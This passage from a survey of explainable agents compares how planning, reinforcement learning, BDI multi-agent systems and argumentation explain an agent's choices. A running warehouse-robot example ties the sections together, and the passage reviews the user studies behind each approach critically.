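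Even a perfectly readable tree for the warehouse robot would leave the user with the same doubt as the rule from Hayes and Shah's system.

### Whether rare behaviour gets lost

The strongest reason to want a readable policy is that a summary may omit the one situation where the agent fails. Suppose the robot gets stuck on one trip in 1,000. The chance of this happening at least once in 50 simulated trips is about 5%, and HIGHLIGHTS can only show moments from those trips. Even if the robot does get stuck, the summary will include the failure only if it scores higher than other moments, and the scores come from the agent's own action values, which didn't predict the failure.

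Recent studies are only indirectly relevant to this problem. The experts who checked the text summaries in 2025 had watched two minutes of video, so they could not tell whether rare behaviour was missing. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) uses summaries to help a person decide when to take control from an agent, where an omission could have serious consequences. Its summaries are again selected from simulated runs.

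*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out that summaries can mislead even about common behaviour. If each agent has its own graph highlighting its most likely actions, the highlighted actions combined may not be what the team usually does. Suppose two robots both take the long corridor on 20% of runs, and on the other 80% exactly one of them does, each equally often. Each robot then takes the long corridor on 60% of runs, so the two graphs would show both robots there, although they both take it on only 20% of runs.

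Readable policies have this problem too. Ringer and Tokic's method judges an edit by running the tree, so it could remove a branch that handles a rare emergency if no emergency occurs during those runs. A readable copy can also misrepresent the policy it came from. Milani and colleagues warn that explaining such a copy doesn't explain the original. For example, the original network correctly handled the position that the 31-node Pong tree got wrong, so someone using the tree only to understand the network would have blamed the network for the tree's mistake. This objection doesn't apply if the tree replaces the network, but the tree's mistakes then affect what the agent does.

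That flaw was also found by the solver's search, not by someone reading the tree. For rare failures, the main advantage of a simple policy may be that a computer can check every case. In one comparison, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a state could change before the policy's action changed. This took under 3 seconds per state for a tree. For a network, four of the five checks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth had not finished after an hour.

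But the solver also needs a model of the environment to prove that a policy never fails. Bastani and colleagues had one for their simplified game but not for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that their 769-node tree never loses there. Many learned policies come without such a model and have the same limitation.

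## Multi-agent systems: explanation by beliefs, goals and the actions of others

Researchers have to reconstruct the reasons for a learned policy's actions from action values, clips or rules, because the policy doesn't store them. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents used in multi-agent systems research store their reasons as explicit beliefs and goals, which a program can later use to generate an explanation. Researchers in this field also have to explain actions that make sense only given what other agents are doing.

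### Reading an explanation off a goal tree

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of agents comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain each other's deliberate actions in similar terms, citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", his word for liking or disliking an action or its outcome. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues write in *Why Bad Coffee?* that there is evidence people explain robots' behaviour in the same way.

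A BDI agent's program can usually be drawn as a goal tree, which breaks a goal into smaller goals and finally into actions. Some goals require every branch below them, sometimes in a fixed order. Others require the agent to choose one branch, and each branch may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. The warehouse robot's tree might look like this:

- Deliver the parcel (do both, in order)
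  - Reach the shelf (choose one)
    - Take the long corridor
    - If the arm is folded: take the short corridor
    - If the arm is unfolded: fold the arm, then take the short corridor
  - Put the parcel down

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives rules for answering "why did you do that?" from such a tree. The answer contains three kinds of reason:

- **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. The rules skip "choose one" goals, because the option the agent chose is more informative.
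- **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, together with failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- **Valuings** are the agent's preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

For the long corridor, the rules produce: "I wanted to deliver the parcel. My arm was not folded. I preferred the long corridor to folding my arm and taking the short one." Winikoff and colleagues also label each option with its effects, such as cost or distance, so the robot could add that the long corridor is quicker. A person would probably shorten this to "I believed the short corridor needs a folded arm, and I wanted to arrive soon," which also gives the user the information she was missing.

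It does so only because the programmer listed all three ways to reach the shelf. Without the last option, the robot would act the same way on this trip, but its answer would not include the comparison with folding. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out that two agents can act identically and still explain themselves differently. They advise programmers to make every goal and belief in the tree meaningful to a user, even where the agent could work without it.

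This kind of explanation can be useful even when the robot is wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that the robot's arm is unfolded when it is folded. The robot says "My arm was not folded", but the user can see that it is folded, so she discovers the fault. Model reconciliation in its original form can't help here, because it corrects only the user's model.

### Goals or beliefs

Even a small tree can produce a long list of reasons, so early researchers studied which one to give. Harbers and colleagues report three studies of characters in training simulations, where trainees need to understand why a simulated colleague acted as it did.

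In one of them, 20 people with no firefighting experience read descriptions of 16 actions by a lead firefighter and picked the most useful of four explanations for each. The table shows how often they picked each kind of explanation, grouped by how the action relates to the goal above it.

| The goal requires | The goal itself | The goal above that | A belief | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
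| all branches, in any order | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| all branches, in a fixed order | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| one branch | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| a branch only under some condition | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

When the firefighter had chosen between options, people overwhelmingly wanted to know the belief that decided the choice. The warehouse user is in this position, and she needs to know the belief about the arm.

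Participants in the other two studies favoured goals. For actions in a fixed sequence, eight navy instructors preferred the goal directly above the action in 51% of cases and a belief in 28%. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues had 30 people rate explanations of a simulated cook making pancakes. For choices between options, explanations by goal averaged 3.0 out of 5 and explanations by belief 2.4.

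Harbers and colleagues suggest that expertise accounts for the difference. The instructors and the pancake cooks knew the task, and the people reading about firefighting did not. Beliefs are harder to guess than goals, so a novice may learn more from explanations that state them, while an expert may forget that a novice needs them. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in task and method, and none compared experts with novices on the same actions.

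The ratings were also mediocre, at 2.9 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Harbers and colleagues describe these scores as above the average of 2.5, but the midpoint of the scale is 3. A likely reason for the mediocre ratings is that each explanation contained only one goal or belief. When the same 30 people could choose elements from the cook's goal tree themselves, they selected 1.7 on average, often one belief and one goal. Broekens and colleagues concluded that every action seemed to need at least one element besides its goal.

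### What the agent values

Beliefs and goals often don't determine which option an agent chooses. If the robot can reach the shelf by either corridor, its preference explains which one it takes. Winikoff and colleagues added valuings to account for such preferences.

They first tested the idea with a story about an academic looking for coffee. He can get poor coffee free from a kitchen, good coffee free from a colleague's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. Each of 109 people read what he did and ranked five explanations. The two highest-ranked explanations both included valuings. One was only a specific comparison, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop", and the other combined a more general valuing ("This is the best possible coffee available") with beliefs. People preferred the combination in two of the three versions of the story.

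In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) used a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket home. People again ranked five explanations, which combined up to four elements: beliefs, desires, valuings, and links of the form "I needed to buy a ticket in order to take the bus".

| Element | Odds that people prefer an explanation containing it |
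|---|---|
| Valuing | 11 times as high |
| Belief | 2.3 times as high |
| Desire | 1.7 times as high |
| Link | 0.3 times as high |

The explanation with valuings and beliefs ranked first overall. It was longer than two of the others, which counts against the earlier practice of giving a single reason.

The striking figure for valuings comes from only five explanations of one event. The owner usually walks or cycles, so the obvious question is why the assistant chose the bus, and only the valuing compared the options (the bus was quickest). Valuings might matter much less for an action that involves no choice. The evidence on links is weaker still, because only the longest explanation contained one, and Winikoff and Sidorenko don't recommend dropping links on this basis.

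### Shorter answers to contrastive questions

Winikoff's 2026 paper adapts the rules to questions of the form "why X instead of F?". It uses the foil, F, to filter out goals that X and F share and the preconditions of earlier actions, since the user evidently found those unsurprising. The remaining explanation concerns the point in the tree where X and F diverge.

If the warehouse user asks why the robot took the long corridor instead of the short one, the answer leaves out the goal of delivering the parcel but keeps the unfolded arm and the preference for the long corridor over folding the arm. In the coffee story, the full explanation of why the agent fetched its own staff card has six parts, including the fact that a colleague named Ann is out of her office. Asked "why not borrow a colleague's card?", the agent gives only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use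 it.

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same, however long the full one became.

He then tested whether people benefit from explanations. The analysis covers 104 people, each of whom saw three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations, and one received no explanations.

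| Median trust (out of 5) | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(In another passage, the paper gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round.)

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither differed significantly from giving no explanation. For two of the six decisions, people given a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Kaptein's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, reports that children who get no explanation may follow a robot's suggestions more often.

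Neither finding shows that explanations are harmful. Trust is only desirable if the system is trustworthy, and Winikoff's participants never saw a system make a mistake, so the study can't show whether explanations help people notice errors. Some of its positive results are also weak. For example, contrastive explanations improved people's sense of understanding for only one decision out of six, and with six tests, that result (p = 0.04) could easily be due to chance.

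People's preferences were also divided, with the contrastive explanation favoured for two decisions and the full one for two others. One of the decisions for which people preferred the full explanation involved a robot flipping a pancake. The question was why it used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so the contrastive answer omitted the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. That answer didn't help anyone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment. Winikoff advises letting users state the foil themselves.

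### How much of the field this covers

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research from 2008 to 2018 on agents and robots that explain their own behaviour. The review covered 62 papers, selected from an initial 303. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) was the most common named architecture, but only nine papers used it. Another 18 used ad hoc methods, and 22 didn't state how they generated explanations.

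Thirty-nine of the 62 papers used no theory of how people explain things, so the reliance on Malle's work described above is not typical. About 59% included a user study, 32% had no evaluation, and only 16% adapted explanations to the individual user.

Almost all the papers dealt with a robot or agent explaining itself to a person, and very few with agents explaining themselves to each other. A year later, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, still described explanation in multi-agent systems as under-explored. Most BDI explanations therefore come from multi-agent systems research without involving more than one agent. (Agents that argue with one another belong to argumentation.)

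### When the reason is another robot

Suppose that on another trip the warehouse robot sets out with its arm already folded. The short corridor would take 4 minutes, but a second robot will block it for the next 5. Waiting and then driving would take 9 minutes, so the robot uses the long corridor, which takes 6.

If its tree includes the condition that the corridor is clear, a BDI robot can report that the corridor was blocked. That may satisfy the user, but a warehouse manager is more likely to ask why the two robots needed the same corridor at the same time, and neither robot's tree contains the answer. Explanation matters to teammates as well as observers. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) treats it as an aid to coordination when people and agents depend on each other to finish a task.

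In multi-agent path finding, a planner computes routes for many robots at once so that none collide. A supervisor who must approve the plan may find it hard to check, because two lines that cross on a map could mean a collision or two robots passing the same spot at different times. Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, proposed splitting the plan into time segments within which no two paths cross. The supervisor sees one picture per segment and can check each at a glance.

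If the first robot waited for the short corridor, the plan would need two pictures, one of the second robot in the corridor and one of the first robot driving through afterwards. With the first robot in the long corridor, one picture is enough. The fewer pictures a plan needs, the easier it is to check, so a planner can accept a somewhat slower plan that needs fewer of them. The pictures show that the plan is safe, but not why the planner chose it over another safe plan.

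Learned policies for several agents have no such plan to divide. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build one from simulated runs. They describe each joint state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a task is finished, and estimate how often the team moves from one state to another. They then show the most likely route to the goal as a chart of who does which task and who cooperates. Because the chart covers the whole team, it avoids the misleading combinations that separate graphs for each agent can produce.

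Their system also answers questions such as "when do the agents do this?" and "why don't they do that now?", extending Hayes and Shah's method for a single robot. In a user study, people answered questions about the agents significantly better when given the explanations. A follow-up in 2023 handled questions about a sequence of tasks. For example, the warehouse manager could ask why the second robot doesn't finish in the corridor before the first one sets out. The system checks whether the policy could ever produce the sequence the user expected and, if not, identifies what prevents it. As with other abstractions, the answer can only mention facts that the designer included.

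### Finding causes by simulating other futures

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for causes more directly in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their system, CEMA, rewinds a simulation to a moment before the decision and runs it forward many times, with the agents behaving somewhat differently each time. It then checks which differences correlate with whether the agent makes the same decision. It also compares the agent's rewards in runs with and without that decision to identify what the decision was for.

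Suppose the simulator produces 100 futures from the start of the warehouse trip, and the second robot blocks the corridor in 50 of them. The first robot takes the long corridor in all 50 and in none of the others. The blockage is clearly the cause, and finding it did not require drawing a causal graph in advance, which Madumal and colleagues had to do for their agents.

The simulated runs have to stay close to what actually happened, because the result depends on what the simulator varies. If it also started the robot with an unfolded arm in half the runs, and the second robot blocked the corridor in only a tenth of them, the robot would take the long corridor in every run with an unfolded arm and in 10% of runs with a folded one, a difference of 90 percentage points. It would take the long corridor in every run with a blockage and in 50% of runs without one, a difference of only 50 points.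 The arm would look like the more important cause, although on this trip it was folded and the blockage alone made the robot take the long corridor.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on simulated self-driving cars, which often change lanes because another car is about to slow down. CEMA identified the right causes even with many other vehicles on the road. In a user study, people rated its explanations about as highly as good explanations written by other people.

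*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* describes a 2025 system from the same group that lets a language model choose which simulations to run. The model can simulate what would happen if a car acted differently or were not there, then use the result to choose another simulation before it writes an explanation. The researchers tested the system with five language models in ten driving scenarios. Access to the simulator made explanations more correct for all five models and helped a reader predict the car's goal for four of them. But the reader and judge was another language model, so these results don't show how much the simulations would help people.

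### Ascribing beliefs to agents that have none

A BDI explanation is accurate because it gives the beliefs and goals the agent actually used. A neural network has no goal tree, so anyone who explains its behaviour in terms of beliefs has to infer them from outside, and several different sets of beliefs may fit the same behaviour.

A robot might learn to take the long corridor whenever its arm is unfolded. An observer might explain this by saying that the robot believes folding takes 3 minutes. But its network might have greatly overestimated the folding time, or the robot might hardly ever have tried folding during training. If engineers fitted an arm that folds in 1 minute, folding it and taking the short corridor would take 5 minutes, and a BDI robot with an updated belief would switch to that route. The trained robot might keep taking the long corridor until someone retrained it, and a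 user who had trusted the observer's explanation would not understand why.

Harbers and colleagues see a version of this problem in Debrief, a 1994 system that explained the behaviour of simulated fighter pilots. Debrief inferred a pilot's beliefs without access to the actual ones. To avoid this, they built the agent and its explanations from the same tree, but that approach cannot explain an agent that has already been trained.

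One reply is that people will ascribe beliefs to an agent anyway. Anjomshoae and colleagues point out that users who get no explanation make up their own, which may be wrong and sometimes dangerous. An ascription that researchers have checked against the agent's behaviour could well be better than a guess. But users may take it more seriously than their own guess because it seems to come from the system.

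Winikoff suggests a way to check ascriptions. A policy graph records which situations an agent gets into and what it does next, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have already used such graphs to answer "why?" questions. If the robot reaches the shelf on 98 of 100 trips after entering the long corridor, it is reasonable to say that it enters the corridor in order to reach the shelf. An intention in this sense is a summary of what the agent reliably does. We can safely use it to predict behaviour in familiar situations, but not to answer questions about the faster arm, which is not in the record.

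Combining the two kinds of agent moves the difficulty from explaining actions to explaining beliefs. In a BDI agent with learned parts, a network might process a camera image and produce the belief that the short corridor is blocked. The robot can then truthfully report that it took the long corridor because it believed the short one was blocked. But if the user can see that the short corridor is empty, she will want to know where that belief came from, and the goal tree doesn't contain that information.

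## Argumentation: explanation as a case that can be attacked and defended

Argumentation researchers build explanations around objections, such as a user disputing one of a robot's beliefs. A BDI robot's goal tree does not include a reply to such an objection. In *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, Fan and Toni (2015) adopt the philosopher Newton-Smith's view that explaining a belief means justifying it. A justification has to survive the objections to it, so on this view a good explanation shows the objections and how the system answered them.

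Argumentation addresses a long-standing complaint that explanations from symbolic AI systems are weak on justification and on dealing with criticism. Čyras and colleagues report this complaint in their 2020 overview and add that a system isn't explainable merely because it works with symbols.

### Which arguments to accept

Most of this research uses Phan Minh Dung's 1995 definition of an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. Once someone has drawn up the framework, which arguments to accept depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on the arguments' content. A framework for the warehouse might have four arguments.

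| | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot should take the short corridor, which takes 4 minutes. | – |
| B | The short corridor requires a folded arm, and folding first makes that route slower (7 minutes against 6). | A |
| C | The arm is already folded. | B |
| D | The sensor reports that the arm is unfolded. | C |

Mahesar and Parsons (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, give the standard definitions:

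- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks another member.
- A set **defends** an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A set is **complete** if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The **grounded extension** is the smallest complete set.

To find the grounded extension, a program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. Nothing attacks D, so the program accepts D and rejects C. That removes the only attack on B, so the program accepts B and rejects A. The grounded extension is {B, D}, and the robot should not take the short corridor.

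The grounded extension can be empty when evidence conflicts. Suppose a camera image shows a folded arm, so that C and D attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The framework still has two stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. One is {B, D}, which is right if the sensor works, and the other is {A, C}, which is right if the camera works. A robot that has to move must pick one of them, although the empty grounded extension accurately reflects that the evidence does not settle which is right.

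### From accepted arguments to a dialogue

Knowing that B belongs to an acceptable set doesn't explain B. If the framework also contained the argument "the shelf has room for the parcel", which nothing attacks, the grounded extension would include it, although it is irrelevant to the choice of corridor. Fan and Toni therefore require every other argument in an explanation to help defend the argument being explained, either by attacking one of its attackers or by defending another argument that does. The only explanation of B is then {B, D}.

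An argument can have several explanations. In Fan and Toni's example, someone looking for a cheap and quiet place to stay in London chooses a student hall, and the objections are "why not the John Howard Hotel?" and "why not the Ritz?". The shortest explanation is that neither hotel is cheap. Another is that the John Howard isn't quiet and the Ritz is fully booked, and the longest gives all these reasons. Both objections are foils in Miller's sense, so this kind of explanation is contrastive, provided the user's foil is already in the framework.

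A dispute tree presents the same reasoning as a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent opens with the argument in question. The opponent raises every attack on each of the proponent's arguments, and the proponent may answer each attack with one counterattack. The proponent wins if it answers every attack and no argument appears on both sides. Fan and Toni proved that the proponent's arguments in a winning tree form an explanation.

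The tree for B has a single branch, from B to C to D, which a program can turn into a conversation. The robot says that the short corridor would take 7 minutes because it would have to fold its arm first. The user objects that the arm is already folded, and the robot replies that its sensor shows the arm unfolded. When a camera reading conflicts with the sensor's, the tree for B alternates between C and D forever. B is defensible because each objection gets a reply, but the debate never reaches an undisputed argument.

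The proponent loses the tree for A because no argument attacks D. Fan and Toni's definition explains only arguments that can be defended, so it gives no explanation for A, the argument the user cares about. The survey *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that look for changes to the framework that would reverse the verdict. Deleting D would make A acceptable, so the robot could say that it would have taken the short corridor if the sensor had reported a folded arm.

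### Arguments for a plan

The warehouse framework is small enough to write by hand, but for larger tasks a program can build the arguments from the task model. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) uses argument schemes, which are templates with premises, a conclusion and a list of critical questions someone could raise. Its template for answering "why this action?" is roughly that the robot should take the action because the action's preconditions hold now and it leads to a state where a goal holds.

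The word "should" is too strong. The long corridor has no preconditions and gets the robot to the shelf, so under the template the robot should take it. But once the arm is folded, the template leads to the same conclusion for both corridors. In the 2021 version, Mahesar and Parsons drop the premise about the goal and conclude only that the robot *can* take the action.

The later version adds a dialogue. The user asks whether the plan can be a solution, and the planner replies with an argument that goes through the plan from the start state to the goal. The user can then question any action, state or goal in that argument. Each question counts as an attack and each answer as a counterattack. Mahesar and Parsons show that the argument for a plan belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the plan is valid, meaning that every precondition holds and the plan reaches its goal.

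The warehouse user does not doubt that the plan is valid. Folding the arm and taking the short corridor is also a valid plan, so the planner could defend it just as successfully, and none of the critical questions is about why one valid plan is better than another. The result also assumes that the user believes only the facts in the planner's task model, which rules out the misunderstanding that made her ask. Finally, the explanation counts as acceptable when the user stops asking questions, even if she has only given up.

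Fan (2018), in *On Generating Explainable Plans with Assumption-Based Argumentation*, uses arguments both to find a plan and to explain it. In *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Čyras, Fan and colleagues define this kind of argumentation by rules, assumptions and contraries. An argument uses rules to derive a claim from assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its claim is the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions. Fan translates each action into an assumption, so the robot may take the action unless a precondition fails or the robot takes a different action at the same step. Facts persist from one step to the next unless an action changes them. Fan proved that a plan of a fixed length exists exactly when the claim that the robot reaches its goal has an explanation in Fan and Toni's sense.

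This method also explains why a plan fails. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a player moves discs between rods, a plan that puts a large disc on a small one is invalid. The explanation is the precondition that the plan breaks: a disc must be smaller than whatever it lands on. If the warehouse user proposed driving straight down the short corridor, the explanation would be the unmet precondition "arm folded", which is the fact she lacks. But Fan's planning tasks have no costs, so the method would provide no reason against folding the arm first.

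### Arguments for a schedule

Argumentation can also show that one option is better than another. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) deals with schedules that divide jobs among machines, or tasks among nurses, so that all the work finishes as early as possible. An optimiser proposes a schedule, the user asks about a different one, and the system explains what, if anything, is wrong with the user's schedule.

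Each argument assigns one job to one machine, and two arguments attack each other if they give the same job to different machines. A schedule is a set of such arguments. The set is a stable extension if and only if it assigns each job to exactly one machine. With two or more machines, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and would be useless here.

The method finds possible improvements by changing the attacks. Suppose robot 1 has deliveries of 10 and 20 minutes and robot 2 has one of 10 minutes, so the work takes 30 minutes. Giving robot 1's short delivery to robot 2 would cut this to 20. The method therefore deletes the attack by "robot 1 makes this delivery" on "robot 2 makes this delivery". The schedule no longer attacks every argument outside it, so it isn't stable, and the missing attack identifies the better move. Swapping the 20-minute delivery for robot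 2's delivery would also cut the time to 20 minutes. The method records this swap by adding an attack between two assignments in the schedule, which makes the schedule conflict with itself.

The method represents the user's own decisions in the same way, by adding or removing attacks. If a nurse is ill, every argument that assigns her a task attacks itself. If a manager insists on an assignment, the method deletes all attacks on it. A template then turns the attack or missing attack into a sentence, such as "the schedule can be improved by moving job 1 to nurse 2".

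The method checks only single moves and swaps, so it can approve a schedule that isn't the best. Suppose robot 1 has two 6-minute deliveries and robot 2 has four deliveries that take 2, 2, 3 and 3 minutes. The robots finish all the deliveries in 12 minutes, and no single move or swap shortens that time. But they would finish in 11 minutes if each robot made one delivery of each length. Čyras and colleagues accept this limit because finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so in general nobody knows how to prove quickly that a schedule is optimal.

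Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*, extended the method to field workers who travel between jobs and need particular skills and equipment. They built it into a tool for Terranova, a company that makes software for utilities, and tested it on 28 of its employees. Each employee repaired half of their faulty schedules by hand and the other half with the tool. Overall, employees answered 54% of questions correctly by hand and 74% with the tool, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

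The tool is clearly useful, but the study provides little evidence about whether its explanations help. Users could pick from a list of suggested improvements, so much of the gain may come from the computer's search for them. The researchers also counted a revised schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, which favours people who used the tool. On one question, the tool recommended a suboptimal schedule, and every respondent gave a finishing time that was optimal by the tool's standards. Another question required people to move a piece of equipment from one worker to another. The tool kept suggesting that they move the job, which didn't help, and only 29% of respondents found a correct schedule.

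### Arguing from separate knowledge bases

In the planning and scheduling methods, every argument comes from the system's model. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) lets the user argue from her own beliefs. The method has the same aim as model reconciliation, but the system doesn't need to know in advance what she believes.

The system and the user each have a knowledge base, a set of logical statements that the other cannot see. The user's contains what she thinks the system knows, and it can be empty. An argument is a smallest consistent set of statements that proves a claim, and it counters another argument if their premises contradict each other. The two sides take turns, and four moves are available:

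- **Query:** the user asks for an argument for a claim.
- **Support:** the system gives one.
- **Refute:** either side gives a counterargument, which may use statements the other side has already made.
- **Understand:** either side acknowledges that it has nothing to add.

Suppose the warehouse user thinks that folding the arm takes 1 minute. She asks why the long corridor is best, and the robot answers that it takes 6 minutes, while the short one takes 7 because the robot has to fold the arm first. She objects that folding takes 1 minute, so the short corridor should take only 5. The robot counters that folding takes 3 minutes, and she has no further objection. Her objection tells the robot what she believes about the folding time, whereas in the original form of model reconciliation the robot would have had to guess this belief and could have missed it.

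The last move is called "understand" rather than "agree" because the aim is for the user to see the decision from the system's point of view, even if she still thinks it is wrong. Vasileiou and colleagues proved that every dialogue ends, since the knowledge bases are finite and neither side may repeat itself. They also proved that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that the user's updated knowledge base entails the decision. This follows almost directly from their update rule, which adds the system's premises and deletes any of the user's beliefs that contradict them. The result shows that the dialogue contains enough information, but it doesn't establish that a real person would take it in.

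They first compared the method with one-message model reconciliation in simulations that covered 16 sizes of knowledge base and four levels of conflict. The dialogue made the user's knowledge base more similar to the system's in 62 of the 64 combinations. But similarity is a doubtful measure of understanding, because reciting the system's whole knowledge base to the user would score highest. The largest dialogues also took 402 to 556 moves, which is far too many for a human user.

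They then asked 97 people to find out why a home robot called Roomie had lost its internet connection. One group read a single explanation from the robot. The other could choose up to four follow-up questions, which the researchers had written as counterarguments to what Roomie said. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions.

| | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
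|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The gap in comprehension is very large, but the score of 0.30 is suspicious. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 1 on average. People who read the single explanation scored much lower, which suggests that the story or the explanation led them to wrong answers. The app, for example, displayed the status "connected" because it was out of date. The dialogue group also received more information. The experiment therefore shows that people learn more when they can ask for more, but not that exchanging arguments and counterarguments caused the improvement. The people who asked more questions may also have been more careful readers.

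### Markov decision processes and learned policies

In 2011 Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith presented an argumentation interface for Markov decision processes that explains in English why a policy recommends an action. It uses the task model, the policy and some domain knowledge. Like the course adviser that Khan and colleagues built two years earlier, it explains a policy for a task whose probabilities and rewards are already known.

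A learned policy is harder to argue for. The 2021 survey by Čyras and colleagues lists argumentation-based explanations for recommender systems, classifiers, planners and schedulers, but none for reinforcement learning. It does note that reinforcement learning has something in common with argument, since it learns from positive and negative rewards. Reward decomposition already produces reasons for and against an action. For the short corridor, the 2 minutes saved on driving are a reason in favour, and the 3 minutes spent on folding are a reason against.

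Dung's framework can't weigh these reasons because it represents only attacks between arguments and doesn't rank arguments by strength. Quantitative bipolar frameworks, which the survey also covers, add supporting arguments and give each argument a numerical strength. With suitable strengths, the reason against the short corridor would outweigh the reason in favour.

Such an argument may not be accurate. The survey distinguishes complete explanations, where the framework matches the system exactly, from approximate ones, where it matches only in part. Fan's planning method and the scheduling method are complete, because the researchers proved that the framework and the system correspond. The explanations for neural networks in the survey are approximate, so the robot could win a debate with an argument that played no part in its network's choice. Ascribing beliefs to an agent that has none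 carries the same danger.

### Effort, computing time and evidence

If a designer has to foresee each objection and reply, argumentation may be no easier than programming a BDI agent with a detailed goal tree. The planning and scheduling methods avoid this work by generating the arguments from an existing task model, but they can generate only the objections that the model contains. If the user wants to keep robots away from the busy packing area beside the long corridor, and the model doesn't include it, these methods won't generate an argument about it. Dialectical reconciliation lets her raise the point, as long as she can state it in the system's logical language.

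Deciding which arguments to accept can also take a long time, depending on which kind of extension the system uses. A program can find the grounded extension quickly. Finding a stable extension is NP-hard, but checking whether a given set is stable is fast, and in scheduling the optimiser or the user has already supplied the set to check. With 100 jobs and 10 machines there are 1,000 arguments, and checking a schedule takes on the order of a million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Building arguments from logical statements is slower. In simulations by Vasileiou and colleagues, it took well under a second for a few hundred statements and 12 to 15 minutes for 800,000. A robot with a small task model would have no trouble, but a system with a very large knowledge base would be too slow for conversation.

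The lack of evidence from users is the most serious of these problems. Vasileiou and colleagues themselves write that very few studies have tested whether argumentation suits people as a form of explanation, though it is natural to expect that it would, since people often justify their own decisions by answering objections. Their experiment and the one at Terranova are a start, but they compared argumentation with a single message and with working by hand. In a more direct test, two groups would get the same facts about the warehouse, one as a list and the other as replies to objections, and both would then predict which corridor the robot would take if its arm could fold in 1 minute.

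## Shared words with different meanings, and how much behaviour each field explains

Planning, reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems and argumentation share much of their vocabulary, but the same word can mean different things in different fields. The table gives the main technical meaning of six words in each field, or the nearest equivalent where a field has no fixed use.

| Word | Planning | Reinforcement learning | Multi-agent systems (BDI) | Argumentation |
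|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the description of the task, or the user's version of it | the rewards and transition probabilities, or the trained network | an account of how agents reason, as in "the BDI model" | the system that the arguments represent |
| Goal | facts that must hold at the end | the highest expected return | something the agent wants, at any level of its goal tree | usually the goal of the task under discussion |
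| Explanation | corrections to the user's beliefs, or a comparison with other plans | what drove a decision, or a readable account of the policy | the beliefs, goals and preferences behind an action | the arguments that defend a conclusion |
| Counterfactual | often a plan with a different choice in it | a change to the input that would change the action | a simulated run in which something goes differently | a change to the framework that would reverse the verdict |
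| Transparent | revealing the goal early (of a plan) | readable by design (of a policy) | open to inspection | open to inspection |
| Local | about one question, such as "why not this goal?" | about one decision in one state | about one action | about one conclusion |

Some words are ambiguous even within a single paper. Milani and colleagues use "model" both for the rewards and transitions, which they say are unknown to the agent in reinforcement learning, and for the trained system that an explanation describes. Someone who asked to see the warehouse robot's model could receive either the rule that the short corridor requires a folded arm or a list of network weights.

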